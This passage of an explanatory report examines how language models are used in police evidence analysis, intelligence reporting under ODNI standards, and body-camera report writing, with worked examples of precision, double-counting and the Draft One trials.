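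Names and other details are much harder to extract from messages on seized phones. In *Combining Knowledge Graphs and NLP to Analyze Instant Messaging Data*, Pozzi, Barbera and colleagues (2025) used real chats from two Italian investigations, one into fraud and one into corruption. They tested how well their software found names, places, dates and similar details in six chats. Its precision was 44% and its recall 21% when only exact matches counted, and 71% and 35% when partial matches counted too. The software used an older kind of language model, not a modern LLM, but abbreviated names and erratic capital letters could also cause problems for newer models.

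Extracting relations from text is also error-prone. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) cites F1 scores of 77.8% and 80.2% for two earlier, specially trained systems on a standard test with 96 types of relation. F1 combines precision and recall. If both were 80%, one in five reported relations would be wrong.

### Most pairs of people have no link

Even a tool that is rarely wrong about any one pair of people can fill a chart with false links. Among 1,000 people there are 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. Suppose that 200 of these pairs are truly linked, and that the tool finds 90% of them but also wrongly links 0.1% of the rest. It reports

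0.9 × 200 = 180 true links, and 0.001 × 499,300 ≈ 499 false links.

Of the 679 links on the chart, 180 are true, a precision of about 27%. Nearly three quarters of the links are false, even though the tool correctly classifies 99.9% of the unlinked pairs. To reach 90% precision while still finding 180 true links, the tool could report at most 20 false ones, or about one for every 25,000 unlinked pairs.

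This problem is worse in larger files, because doubling the number of people roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The next table uses the same error rates and an assumed rate of one true link for every five people.

| People | Pairs | True links reported | False links reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 18 | 5 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 180 | 499 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 1,800 | 49,993 | 3% |

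The chats in the Italian corruption investigation involved 2,351 people, or about 2.8 million pairs. At the same error rate, a tool that compared every pair would report roughly 2,760 false links.

A tool can filter out irrelevant pairs before checking the rest for links, as the system described in *Relation as a Prior* (2025) does. If a filter cut the 499,500 pairs to 5,000 without losing any of the 200 true links, an error rate of 0.1% would produce only about five false links. But the remaining pairs would be the ones that look related, so the tool would probably get more than 0.1% of them wrong.

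The pairs in the OpenSanctions test had already passed a filter for shared features such as similar names. GPT-4o wrongly matched about 4% of the pairs that were really different, but its precision was still 98.8% because most of the pairs were true matches. If only one pair in 100 had been a true match, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 20%.

### Chains of links

Suppose a chart links Doyle to Porter, Porter to a garage owner, and the garage owner to a convicted dealer, and that each link has a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole chain is right is

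0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%.

A chain of five such links would hold about 59% of the time. If the links were only 27% reliable, as in the example with 1,000 people, a three-link chain would hold about 2% of the time.

The errors often won't be independent. If all three links depend on the same decision about who used a phone, they may all be right or all be wrong. The chain could then be more reliable than 73%, but the three links would not be separate pieces of evidence.

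Even a chain with no errors may mean very little. Doyle may know Porter, who buys tyres from the garage owner, who once employed the dealer, yet Doyle may never have heard of the dealer. In a small town, many people are probably within three steps of somebody with a drug conviction. Before treating the chain as suspicious, an analyst would need to know what each relation was, when it existed and how common such chains are among people not involved in the crime.

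### Files with a hidden plot

Researchers can rarely publish tests on classified files, so they often use fictional ones. *VisPile* (2025), for instance, uses 845 invented news reports about events leading up to a kidnapping. Analysts train on similar exercises, where they have to piece together a plot from relevant reports mixed with irrelevant ones.

In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open models on files of 41, 111 and 50 reports. The models summarized individual reports well but mostly missed the implied connections between them. In a file called *Sign of the Crescent*, terrorists plan three attacks, one using a dirty bomb on a container ship. The models described the ship but did not suggest that its cargo might be dangerous.

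Having the LLM add each new report to a growing tree of hypotheses raised the F1 score for separating relevant from irrelevant reports on *Sign of the Crescent* to 0.81, compared with 0.65 for a standard clustering method. The models tested are now old. Early tests of OpenAI's o1 showed a substantial improvement, and current models would probably do much better again.

Yousuf and colleagues also found that a model asked about two people guessed that they were connected because their names were similar. It no longer made that guess when the question included two more people. Guessing from names is reasonable in a puzzle like *Sign of the Crescent*, where one of the plotters uses several similar aliases, but in a real database it could merge the records of the two Khalid Mehmoods.

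Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a fictional file of ten documents and found that it was better at producing theories than at collecting the facts behind them. When they gave it the whole task at once, it covered 10 of the 15 hypotheses in the answer key, while untrained crowd workers covered 4. But it mentioned only 6 of the relevant facts, none in full, while the crowd workers captured 17 completely. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised the number of facts to 9 but cut the number of hypotheses to 3. This was a small test of an old model, but an investigator who receives a plausible theory without the supporting facts still has to do most of the investigating.

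Models score higher on detective fiction. According to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), GPT-4o named the culprit in 84% of the stories in one test, and changing the characters' names lowered this by only about 1 to 3%. The stories came from famous authors, so the model may have seen the plots in training. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) points out that most tests of this kind score the final answer without making the model pick out the evidence for it. A model could therefore pass by naming the right person for the wrong reasons. *From Data Querying to Data Investigations* (2026) introduces a test of 50 fictional murder cases that scores both the verdict and the evidence.

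Another weakness of these exercises as a guide to police work is that they always contain a plot. A model that reported a plot in every file would never be wrong about whether one existed. To measure how often a model reports plots that don't exist, researchers would also have to give it files in which nothing sinister happened.

### When a link is only a lead

Without these tools, often nobody looks through the evidence, and true links that could help a victim or clear a suspect are missed. The Italian investigators told Pozzi and colleagues that analysing all the messages on even one phone was almost impossible in most cases. The corruption investigation had 364,690 messages and 6,273 audio files, and transcribing an hour of speech by hand can take up to eight hours.

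For this purpose, 27% precision may be quite good. In the example with 1,000 people, an officer checking random pairs would have to check about 2,500 to find one true link, compared with fewer than four from the tool's list. At 15 minutes each, checking all 679 links would take about 170 hours, which could be worthwhile in a murder investigation but excessive in a shoplifting case.

This works only if the officer treats each link as a lead. That is safe when someone will check the link before anyone acts against the people it names, because a false link then wastes little more than the officer's time. Before the link is used as a finding in an intelligence assessment or a case summary, or as grounds for an arrest, somebody has to open the original records and confirm that they support the relation, including its direction and date. The officer also needs something more distinctive than a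 name to show that the records concern the same people. If the link is an inference that appears in no record, the report should label it as one and give the innocent explanations that remain.

The Italian investigators were comfortable with occasional transcription errors because they always checked the evidence against the original audio, a step that fully automatic findings lack. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research in that field, found no paper showing that an LLM system fully met the standard for verified intelligence, which includes tracing every claim to its source and having an analyst review the result.

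The lack of a link needs checking too. In one of the Italian cases, a suspect claimed to have arranged a meeting, and investigators asked the researchers to look for traces of it on the phone. If a tool finds only 21% of the names in a set of chats, an empty result is weak evidence that two people were not in contact.

Officers should also delete the links they have disproved, and the chart should clearly mark the ones nobody has checked. The company-matching experiment suggests that one false merge can make the next more likely, and an LLM that later retrieves part of the graph may describe an old guess as an established connection.

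## Intelligence agencies: current use and the standards a report must meet

Police forces have let researchers and inspectors look at some of their AI tools. Intelligence agencies rarely allow this, so the public evidence about their use of LLMs consists mostly of speeches, interviews and written rules. Outsiders can't read a machine-written intelligence report, but the rules are detailed enough to show the standards it must meet.

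### What the CIA has disclosed

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said on 9 April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. He was speaking at an event run by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security.

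Ellis also described AI "coworkers" that the CIA plans to build into its analysts' software over the next few years. They would draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit text for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, and flag trends for analysts to look into. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

The figure of 300 projects is a poor measure of how much analysts rely on AI. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which summarizes a Politico story on the speech, says the CIA "tested" 300 projects in areas such as data processing and translation. Some may never have gone beyond a trial, and many probably had nothing to do with writing reports.

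Even less is known about the AI-generated report. The press accounts don't give its subject, who checked it or who read it, and they differ on how much people were involved. Government Executive wrote only that the CIA used AI to generate it. Politico called it "autonomous" in a passage that OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies* reproduces. The Decoder called it "fully autonomous". The headline of Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, though the article later says that it "may be" the first report with no human involvement. Somebody presumably chose the topic, gave the system its sources and approved the release. Until the CIA says more, the safest reading is that AI generated the text and that the human role is unknown.

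It isn't clear what kind of report this was. A blog account of the speech, Legaltech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), called it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs human sources. If the report came from that directorate, it was probably a raw report, such as a write-up of what a source had said, rather than a finished assessment. But the blog is weak evidence, and the other accounts don't mention the directorate.

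### Osiris and Sable Spear

The CIA was using LLMs well before Ellis's speech. Bajak (2024) reported in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies used Osiris, a CIA tool that runs on unclassified material from public and commercial sources. Osiris writes annotated summaries, and analysts can question its chatbot for more detail. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said that analysts had to be able to show with "absolute certainty" where information came from, and compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend". He wouldn't say whether the CIA used generative AI for anything major on classified networks.

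In 2019, the contractor Rhombus Power searched internet and dark-web data for Chinese fentanyl traffickers and used generative AI to write evidence summaries for potential criminal cases. The Defense Intelligence Agency's head of AI coordinated the project, called Sable Spear. Bajak reports that, compared with human analysts working alone, the operation found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in "illegal or suspicious" trade.

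This figure measures how many more people the AI-assisted search listed, not how accurate the list was. If the human analysts had found 100 people, the AI-assisted search would have listed 500. The published account doesn't give the share of the additional people who were actually trafficking fentanyl, so nobody can calculate the list's precision, and "suspicious" could include a chemical wholesaler with a careless customer. The account also gives no error rate for the summaries.

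Officials sounded more cautious in 2024 than they do now. John Beieler, who led on AI at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, worried about deploying a system quickly and discovering an unexpected effect two or three years later. In June 2026, CIA Director Ratcliffe promised "smart risks" and said the agency couldn't wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*). But he added that good intelligence will always need good judgment, and that only people can decide which path to follow.

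Much less is publicly known about Britain. Semafor says that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was using AI in 2024, but doesn't say what for.

### What a US intelligence report has to do

The American rules grew partly out of intelligence failures. In October 2002, US agencies produced a badly mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction and didn't explain the confidence levels they stated in it. Congress later required regular reviews of analysts' work, and ODNI issued the first version of its analytic standards in 2007.

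The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), is usually called Directive 203. It contains nine tradecraft standards, and an LLM-written summary is most likely to run into four of them:

- Describe how good and how credible the sources are.
- State how uncertain each major judgment is, and why.
- Keep the underlying information separate from the analyst's assumptions and judgments.
- Identify and assess plausible alternative explanations.

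For uncertainty, Directive 203 prescribes a vocabulary. An analyst who states how likely something is must use one of these terms.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
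| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes how solid the basis for a judgment is, which is different from likelihood. You can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. You might think a coup is very likely but have low confidence in that view because it depends on one nervous source. To stop readers confusing the two, Directive 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

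Under ODNI's companion directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever a judgment depends on a source, and should cite the most original source that has the information in a usable form. They must also describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as its access, its motives or the age of the information. ODNI strongly encourages them to add an overall statement about their sources, including which ones meaningfully corroborate each other.

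Directive 203 doesn't apply to purely law enforcement information. Police analysts have separate guides, such as *Intelligence Analysis Standards* (2026) from IALEIA, an international association of law enforcement analysts.

### How a readable summary breaks the rules

Consider four fictional reports about a naval base:

- Human source, 2 May: A port clerk says a cousin in the navy mentioned that missiles may come to Port Selm this summer.
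- Foreign partner service, 6 May: A person who works at the port says the navy plans to bring missiles there this summer. Source note: this is the clerk from the 2 May report.
- Satellite image, 9 May: Workers have laid a large concrete pad beside the dock. It could hold a missile launcher or a cargo crane.
- Intercepted call, 11 May: A naval officer complains that the ministry has cut the budget for new bases.

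An analyst asks an LLM for a key judgment and gets this:

> The navy is likely to move missiles to Port Selm this summer, and we make this judgment with high confidence. Two independent sources report the plan, and satellite imagery shows a missile launch pad under construction.

A busy policymaker might be grateful for those two sentences, but they break all four standards.

The clerk's cousin said that missiles "may" come. "May" isn't in the table because it could mean almost any probability. The model replaced it with "likely", which means 55 to 80%, and so turned a vague remark into a numerical estimate. It also added "high confidence" without giving a reason, and put it in the same sentence as the likelihood. A police summary can also lose hedging, but in an intelligence report the replacement word has an official meaning that a reader can look up.

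The "two independent sources" are one clerk, who was repeating a relative. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the analyst initially gives the move a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, and thinks that the clerk's report is three times as likely to arrive if the plan is real as if it isn't. The report multiplies the odds by three:

1/4 × 3 = 3/4, or about a 43% chance.

Counting the clerk a second time multiplies the odds by three again:

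3/4 × 3 = 9/4, or about a 69% chance.

In ODNI's terms, double-counting has moved the judgment from "unlikely" to "likely". If a local newspaper then printed the clerk's story and the analyst counted that too, the chance would rise to about 87%, or "very likely", even though all the reports came from one conversation between cousins.

The phrase "imagery shows a missile launch pad" presents a judgment as if it were evidence. The image shows concrete. It may be reasonable to conclude that the concrete is for missiles, but the reader needs to know that this is a conclusion. The phrase also omits the other explanation, that the concrete is for a cargo crane. The budget cut is missing too, although Directive 203 tells analysts to acknowledge significant information that counts against a judgment.

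A version that follows the standards might say:

> The navy is unlikely to move missiles to Port Selm this summer, although the chance is not far below even. We have low confidence in this judgment because the only report of a plan is one clerk's second-hand account. A new concrete pad at the port could hold a missile launcher or a cargo crane, and a naval officer has complained of cuts to the budget for new bases. Deliveries of missile equipment would make a move more likely.

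This assumes that the pad and the budget cut roughly cancel out, leaving the chance at 43%. The standard terms are still rather imprecise, because "unlikely" covers both 43% and 21%. Percentages would be more precise, and the Defense Intelligence Agency tried them in two of its major product lines as early as 1976.

A current model given four short reports in one prompt probably wouldn't make these mistakes often. Missing the shared source is the mistake most likely to persist in real work. A search tool may retrieve the partner service's claim without the source note underneath, and the analyst would then see genuine citations to two genuine reports, with no sign that they share a source. Sometimes there will be no note to find, because the partner service has hidden the clerk's identity for protection. A human analyst can also miss the shared source.

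### Extra rules for AI

Directives 203 and 206 apply whether a person or an AI system wrote the draft. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (Directive 505, 2025) adds rules for AI systems. Where relevant, agencies must design and use AI so that staff can still meet the analytic and sourcing standards. Staff remain accountable for analysis that uses AI, and must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Agencies must also audit their AI systems periodically.

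An agency must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data it passes on. Readers of the CIA's first AI-generated report should therefore have known that AI produced it. But the rule makes an exception where operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent disclosure, and a spy agency could apply that exception widely. Agencies must also keep AI output traceable to its inputs, but only "to the maximum extent practicable".

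Material from public and commercial sources has its own citation standard, which ODNI updated in December 2024. Federal News Network reported that the standard covers generative AI. Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, a guide to the standard for open-source analysts, treats the AI tool as a source, which the analyst has to describe well enough for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it. The model version and prompt wording matter because changing either can change the summary. If a data provider has repackaged someone else's information, the citation should identify the original source.

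Citing the tool is sensible, but it is another way that sources can be double-counted. If an assessment cites a newspaper article and an LLM's summary of it, both endnotes refer to a single source. The citation for the summary should make clear that the LLM contributed wording but no new evidence.

### Is the analyst's thinking something a model can do?

Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, argued in the CIA's journal in June 2026 that following rules like these isn't enough. Pfaff sees an analyst's core work as sensemaking, which includes forming hypotheses, deciding between competing interpretations, judging how much confidence to have, and bringing disagreements into the open. Earlier technology mostly gave analysts more data or processed it faster, but people still interpreted it. Pfaff regards generative AI as a co-author because it takes part in the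 interpretation.

Pfaff is especially concerned that, before anyone writes a conclusion, an LLM can influence how an analyst frames the question and which explanations they consider. Fluent text may seem more authoritative than it should, and a hurried analyst may accept it uncritically, a form of automation bias. Pfaff also expects models to pull analysts towards mainstream interpretations, and worries that junior analysts will learn less if they ask a chatbot instead of arguing with a mentor.

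Pfaff also claims that AI cannot think. She writes that an LLM's own answers will state that it can generate patterns but not new knowledge. This is weak evidence, because a model's answers about itself depend heavily on what people wrote about language models in its training data and on how its developers tuned it, and they aren't based on an examination of its internal workings.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with what models have done in 2026. They have found proofs for mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and computers have checked those proofs step by step. The proofs are new knowledge by any ordinary definition. Models can also do some of the things on Pfaff's list, such as forming hypotheses. Even GPT-4 did this better than untrained crowd workers in the test by Li and colleagues.

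Success in mathematics doesn't show that models are good at intelligence analysis, though. A theorem is stated precisely, and a computer can check its proof. An analyst works from incomplete reports, some from people who are lying, and may wait years to find out whether a judgment was correct. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defense intelligence officer whom Bajak quotes, compared the work to a jigsaw in which an opponent steals your pieces and mixes in others from a different puzzle. A model that reasons well from the Port Selm reports would still reach a wrong conclusion if the navy had told the clerk's cousin a false story to see who repeated it.

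Most of Pfaff's practical worries don't depend on the claim that AI can't think. A model that reasons well could be harder to challenge when it is wrong. There is also some evidence for the pull towards mainstream views. In tests by Zahraei and colleagues, which used artificial documents rather than intelligence reports, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less faithful to documents that conflicted with what it had learned in training. Much of an intelligence service's value comes from telling people things they didn't expect, and a model with this tendency would be most likely to soften those reports.

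Ellis's plans also seem closer to sensemaking than to clerical help. He said that the tools "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but would help to draft key judgments. To write a key judgment, somebody has to decide which finding matters most, how likely it is and which explanation to put first. If a model makes those choices in the draft, the analyst edits its answer before thinking through the question.

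Martin's *AI and Expertise* describes intelligence as a delegation: decision-makers hand their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service because they can't do the work firsthand. An analyst who uses an LLM delegates part of that work again. A policymaker can ask the analyst why the assessment changed since last month and who disagreed with it, but the analyst can't answer properly if the important choices were already in the LLM's draft.

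Pfaff proposes that analysts label what AI contributed, describe their prompts, use more than one model, and preserve formal ways to dissent. Under the proposal, agencies would also train analysts in the limits of AI and review cases where it led to a mistake. Labelling would be easy when an analyst pastes in a summary unchanged, much harder after 20 rounds of editing, and hardest when the model's main contribution was to suggest the question.

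### The case for using it anyway

The strongest reason to use LLMs is that analysts can't read everything. *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that agencies are limited less by what they can collect than by what they can prioritize and interpret in time. If nobody would otherwise have opened the satellite image of Port Selm, even a clumsy summary of it could be an improvement.

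Some intelligence officers want to go much further. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time instead of in sequence. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, warns that without change the US agencies could be obsolete before they realize it. He is thinking partly of the people who read intelligence, who can't use even a correct warning of a missile attack if it arrives after the strike.

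Faster reporting, however, shortens the pauses between stages, when people can check each other's work. In emergencies, Directive 206 already lets an agency send out an assessment without full sourcing, but the agency must reissue it with the sources within 30 days. That works for an occasional crisis, but if every report were a continuously updated feed, policymakers could act on several versions before anybody had checked the first.

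I think consistency is a better argument for using LLMs than speed. People made the errors in the 2002 Iraq estimate without an LLM. ODNI requires agencies to review their analysts' work regularly, but a model could check every draft before it went out and apply the same tests each time. It could easily find a likelihood term that isn't in the table, a confidence level in the wrong sentence or a judgment with no endnote. It could also suggest other explanations for a concrete pad.

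An analyst could satisfy the simplest of these checks without improving the assessment. They could split the first sentence of the Port Selm summary to separate "likely" from "high confidence" and add endnotes citing the reports, which would correct the format but leave the judgment wrong. A better checker would open all four reports, notice the source note and object to "two independent sources". Using a different model from the one that wrote the draft would help, since a model may repeat its own misreading when checking its work. But if the partner service had left out the source note to protect the clerk, the reports would not reveal the problem, and somebody would have to call the partner service and ask.

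## Police use and what the trials measured

Researchers have timed police officers with and without an AI report writer, asked supervisors to grade the reports blind, and reviewed the error log of an English witness-statement tool. Every tool they studied writes up a single encounter.

### Which tools police use

Nobody has a complete list of police AI tools, because each force buys or builds its own. Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025) have started one in *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*. They label each tool as experimental, trialled, deployed or "stage unknown", and the same tool can have different labels in different forces. The labels are useful because a news report that police "use" an AI tool could mean anything from a test on old cases to daily work.

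Taka and colleagues found that police rely heavily on private suppliers and are increasingly interested in LLMs. The list is still incomplete. Besides reading public documents, the researchers interviewed nine officers from seven forces, two legal practitioners, two people from industry and three from regulators or oversight bodies. England and Wales have 43 territorial forces, and some of the people the researchers approached refused or never replied.

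The best-documented British tool is ADA, which is still a pilot in Hertfordshire. It drafts witness statements, a risk assessment and a handover summary for the next officer, which makes it a small step towards preparing a whole case file. Calder and colleagues list drafting the MG5 as a possible use. Tools for searching large amounts of evidence include Longeye's chatbot and the software tested in the two Italian investigations.

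Fradella and White report that hundreds of U.S. police departments use Draft One, Axon's tool for writing reports from body-camera recordings. Many others are still testing it. San Francisco police were piloting it for citations and lower-level cases in January, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026). KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) found that a small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI for reports. Officers in a pilot in Warren, Michigan, wrote as little as 10% of the narrative themselves.

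### How Draft One works

Axon launched Draft One in April 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to 404 Media's *Here Is What Axon’s Bodycam Report Writing AI Looks Like*. *No Man’s Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how it produces a report. Software transcribes the audio from the officer's body camera, and the officer enters the type of incident, how serious it was and whether there was an arrest. Draft One sends the transcript and these details to the language model with Axon's instructions. The model then writes a narrative in a standard order: the date, time and officer, then the background, what the officer did, how the suspect reacted, and the grounds for suspicion. *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) reported that an Oklahoma City sergeant who tried Draft One in 2024 had a draft in eight seconds.

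The draft has gaps for the officer to fill. In a sample traffic stop that Axon published, a bracketed note marks where the officer should insert how they measured the driver's speed. Axon says Draft One can also include deliberate mistakes, to check that officers are reading, and can require them to write a certain amount themselves. The officer then edits the report, acknowledges using AI to help write it, and confirms under oath that it is accurate. The digital-rights group EFF found that the original draft disappears when the officer closes the window.

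The sample also shows how a model's paraphrase can lose information. In it, the driver "acknowledged the infraction and expressed unawareness of the speed limit", which is not how drivers talk. The driver might have said, "Yeah, I was doing 40, I didn't see the sign," which is an admission, or "Sorry, officer, what's the limit here?", which probably isn't. A prosecutor who reads only the report can't tell which.

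Draft One works from audio, so its draft can include a bruise or a broken window only if somebody mentions it. Adams and colleagues' training therefore encouraged officers to describe aloud what they were doing and seeing, and to give a spoken summary on camera. This makes the report more complete, but it also makes part of the recording the officer's own account of events.

### Who is buying it, and why

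Departments often buy AI report writing as part of a larger package. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Rialto, California, approved a nine-year, $14.3 million contract that also covers live translation, AI camera search and drones. In Pima County, Arizona, the deputies' union helped defeat a $45 million proposal, partly because it feared the contract would use up money for hiring. Kennewick, Washington, found that its new contract for cameras and Tasers would cost about the same with or without AI. It got the AI features but had not switched them on because it was still deciding whether officers should use them for arrests or only for things like theft reports. The number of departments with a contract is therefore a poor measure of how many use the software.

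The main selling point is saving time. Axon says Draft One halves the time it takes to write a report, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). In 2024 Axon advertised a saving of 82%, a figure from police in Fort Collins, Colorado. A large department could test such a claim before signing a contract. But the Federation of American Scientists points out that about three quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and that most of these have nobody on staff with the expertise to do it.

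### Does it save time?

The best evidence comes from Manchester, New Hampshire, a city of about 115,000 people. In May 2024, Adams and colleagues randomly divided 85 willing patrol officers into two groups. After watching a 17-minute training video, 42 officers used Draft One, while the other 43 wrote reports as usual. The department's computer system recorded when officers opened each of 755 reports and when they submitted it for review. The researchers had published their plan for the main analysis in advance, so they couldn't choose a method after seeing the results.

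Some officers write faster than others, and each wrote several reports, so the researchers used a model that gives every officer a separate average:

average time for an officer = γ₀ + γ₁ × T + that officer's own difference

Here γ₀ is the average time without AI, T is 1 for officers with Draft One and 0 for the rest, and γ₁ is the change in minutes that comes with Draft One. The next table gives γ₁ for the planned analysis and for three later ones that leave out long reports. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

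| Reports included | Average without AI (minutes) | Change with Draft One (minutes) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111.3 | −29.7 | −107 to +48 |
| All but the longest 5% | 47.0 | +2.9 | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 50.6 | +2.1 | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour | 30.4 | +0.4 | −3 to +4 |

This trial's planned analysis shows very little about whether Draft One saves time, although people usually cite the trial as showing that it doesn't. The result is consistent with anything from a saving of 107 minutes per report to a loss of 48. The researchers had expected report times to have a standard deviation of about 47 minutes, and calculated that about 700 reports would be enough to detect a 10-minute saving. The actual standard deviation was 519 minutes, probably because some officers left a report open until their next shift.

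The later analyses are more informative. Without the 5% of reports that took longest, the control group averaged 47 minutes per report. Halving that would have saved about 23 minutes, but the range includes savings of at most four. Excluding those reports is a bit risky, since Draft One might have helped most with them. However, the researchers also ran an analysis that kept all 755 reports and used the logarithm of the time, which stops a few very large values from dominating the result. It puts the effect on a typical report somewhere between 20% faster and 20% slower.

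Draft One almost certainly didn't halve report-writing time in Manchester, but it may have saved a little. The trial could easily have missed a 10% saving, which would be nearly five minutes on a 47-minute report. A comparison of 6,084 reports from a full year didn't find a significant change either.

Part of the explanation is that Draft One writes only the narrative. The officer still has to fill in an entry for each victim, witness, suspect and piece of property. If a report takes 50 minutes and the narrative accounts for 20 of them, halving the narrative time would save 10 minutes, or 20% of the total. Even without Draft One, many officers start from a template for common offences. Officers also have to spend time checking the AI's draft.

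The trial has other limits. It measured only time, and Ian Adams, who led the study, told KQED that it was "in one agency, about one outcome at one point in time". The trial excluded officers who didn't want to take part, each shift got a new commander as it began, and a police shooting took up much of the department's time in the last week.

### Why officers think it does

*Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of the department taken after the trial. Of the officers who had used Draft One, 48% said it saved them time. But the group with Draft One didn't differ significantly from the group without it in how useful officers thought the tool was, or in whether they thought it improved speed or quality. Supervisors thought reports had become better and more complete, and that officers were writing them more efficiently.

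Some of the 48% may have been right, since an average of zero can include officers who saved ten minutes and others who lost ten. But people are bad at judging how long a task takes. Matthew Barter, the Manchester police lieutenant who worked on the trial, told Proof News that Draft One means "a lot less thinking", which feels like saving time. An officer at the end of a night shift might reasonably want that even if it saved no time, but a police chief buying software instead of hiring officers would need it to save time.

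This is a problem for the 82% figure, because it came from officers' own estimates. When Proof News asked about the discrepancy, Axon replied that its figures reflect the experience of many agencies, and that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year. That is 22 minutes per report, close to half of the 47 minutes in Manchester. Checking whether the saving was real would require knowing how long those reports would have taken without Draft One. The Manchester trial has a control group to estimate this for its own reports.

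Anchorage police had also hoped to save a lot of time. They tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department*. The deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts took up much of the time they saved, and EFF says officers also had to add anything they had seen but not said aloud. Anchorage didn't randomly assign officers, so its experience is weaker evidence than the Manchester trial, but the department had good reason to want the product to work.

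### Are the reports any better?

Report-writing software that saves no time could still be worth buying if it made reports more accurate. In 2026, Adams and other researchers tested this with 80 reports from a randomised trial. The reports were rated by 92 officers, all sergeants or above, who had an average of 21.8 years' experience approving reports. They gave 354 sets of ratings without knowing which reports involved AI. The ACLU, which opposes AI-written police reports, says that 20 of the 80 were written with Draft One.

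The reviewers saw no overall difference in quality and would have approved about 22% of the reports in each group, but they rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate. The difference would move an average report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. If AI assistance made no difference to accuracy ratings, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time (p = 0.038). The reviewers couldn't tell which reports involved AI, so prejudice against AI can't explain the lower ratings.

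The finding is fairly weak, though. The reviewers rated six aspects of each report, and with six independent tests there would be about a 21% chance that at least one of them would reach 0.038 by luck:

1 − 0.962^6 ≈ 0.21

In the study's favour, the AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six aspects. If the six scores were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%. But a reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several aspects at once, so these six low scores are weaker evidence than six independent scores would be.

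The reviewers were also judging only how accurate the reports seemed. Counting the mistakes would require comparing every report with its recording. An experienced sergeant may notice that a story is inconsistent, but can't tell from the report alone that it says "threats" where the witness said "no threats". The real difference in accuracy could be larger than the ratings suggest, or there might be none.

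Computer analysis of the text showed that the AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read. Reviewers also thought they were less complete, but approved them just as often.

### Axon's own study

Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* found a more favorable result. Without knowing which were which, 24 outside experts in policing, criminal law, and equity and inclusion rated 59 reports by officers alone and 59 that officers had written with Draft One. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Draft One reports averaged 4.06 and the others 3.93. The Draft One reports scored significantly higher on terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

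The five categories do not include accuracy. "Objectivity" here means only that a report contains no unsupported opinions. A report that described a nonexistent knife in calm, grammatical prose could get top marks in four of the categories, and perhaps all five. The study's summary says that Axon's calibration of Draft One "ensures that the generated narratives remain factual and reliable", but nobody had measured this.

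The two studies probably disagree mostly because they measured different things. Axon asked about the things language models do best. Its definition of coherence includes spelling and grammar, and most people would expect GPT-4 to do better than a tired officer at both. The 2026 study also asked about accuracy, where Draft One did worst.

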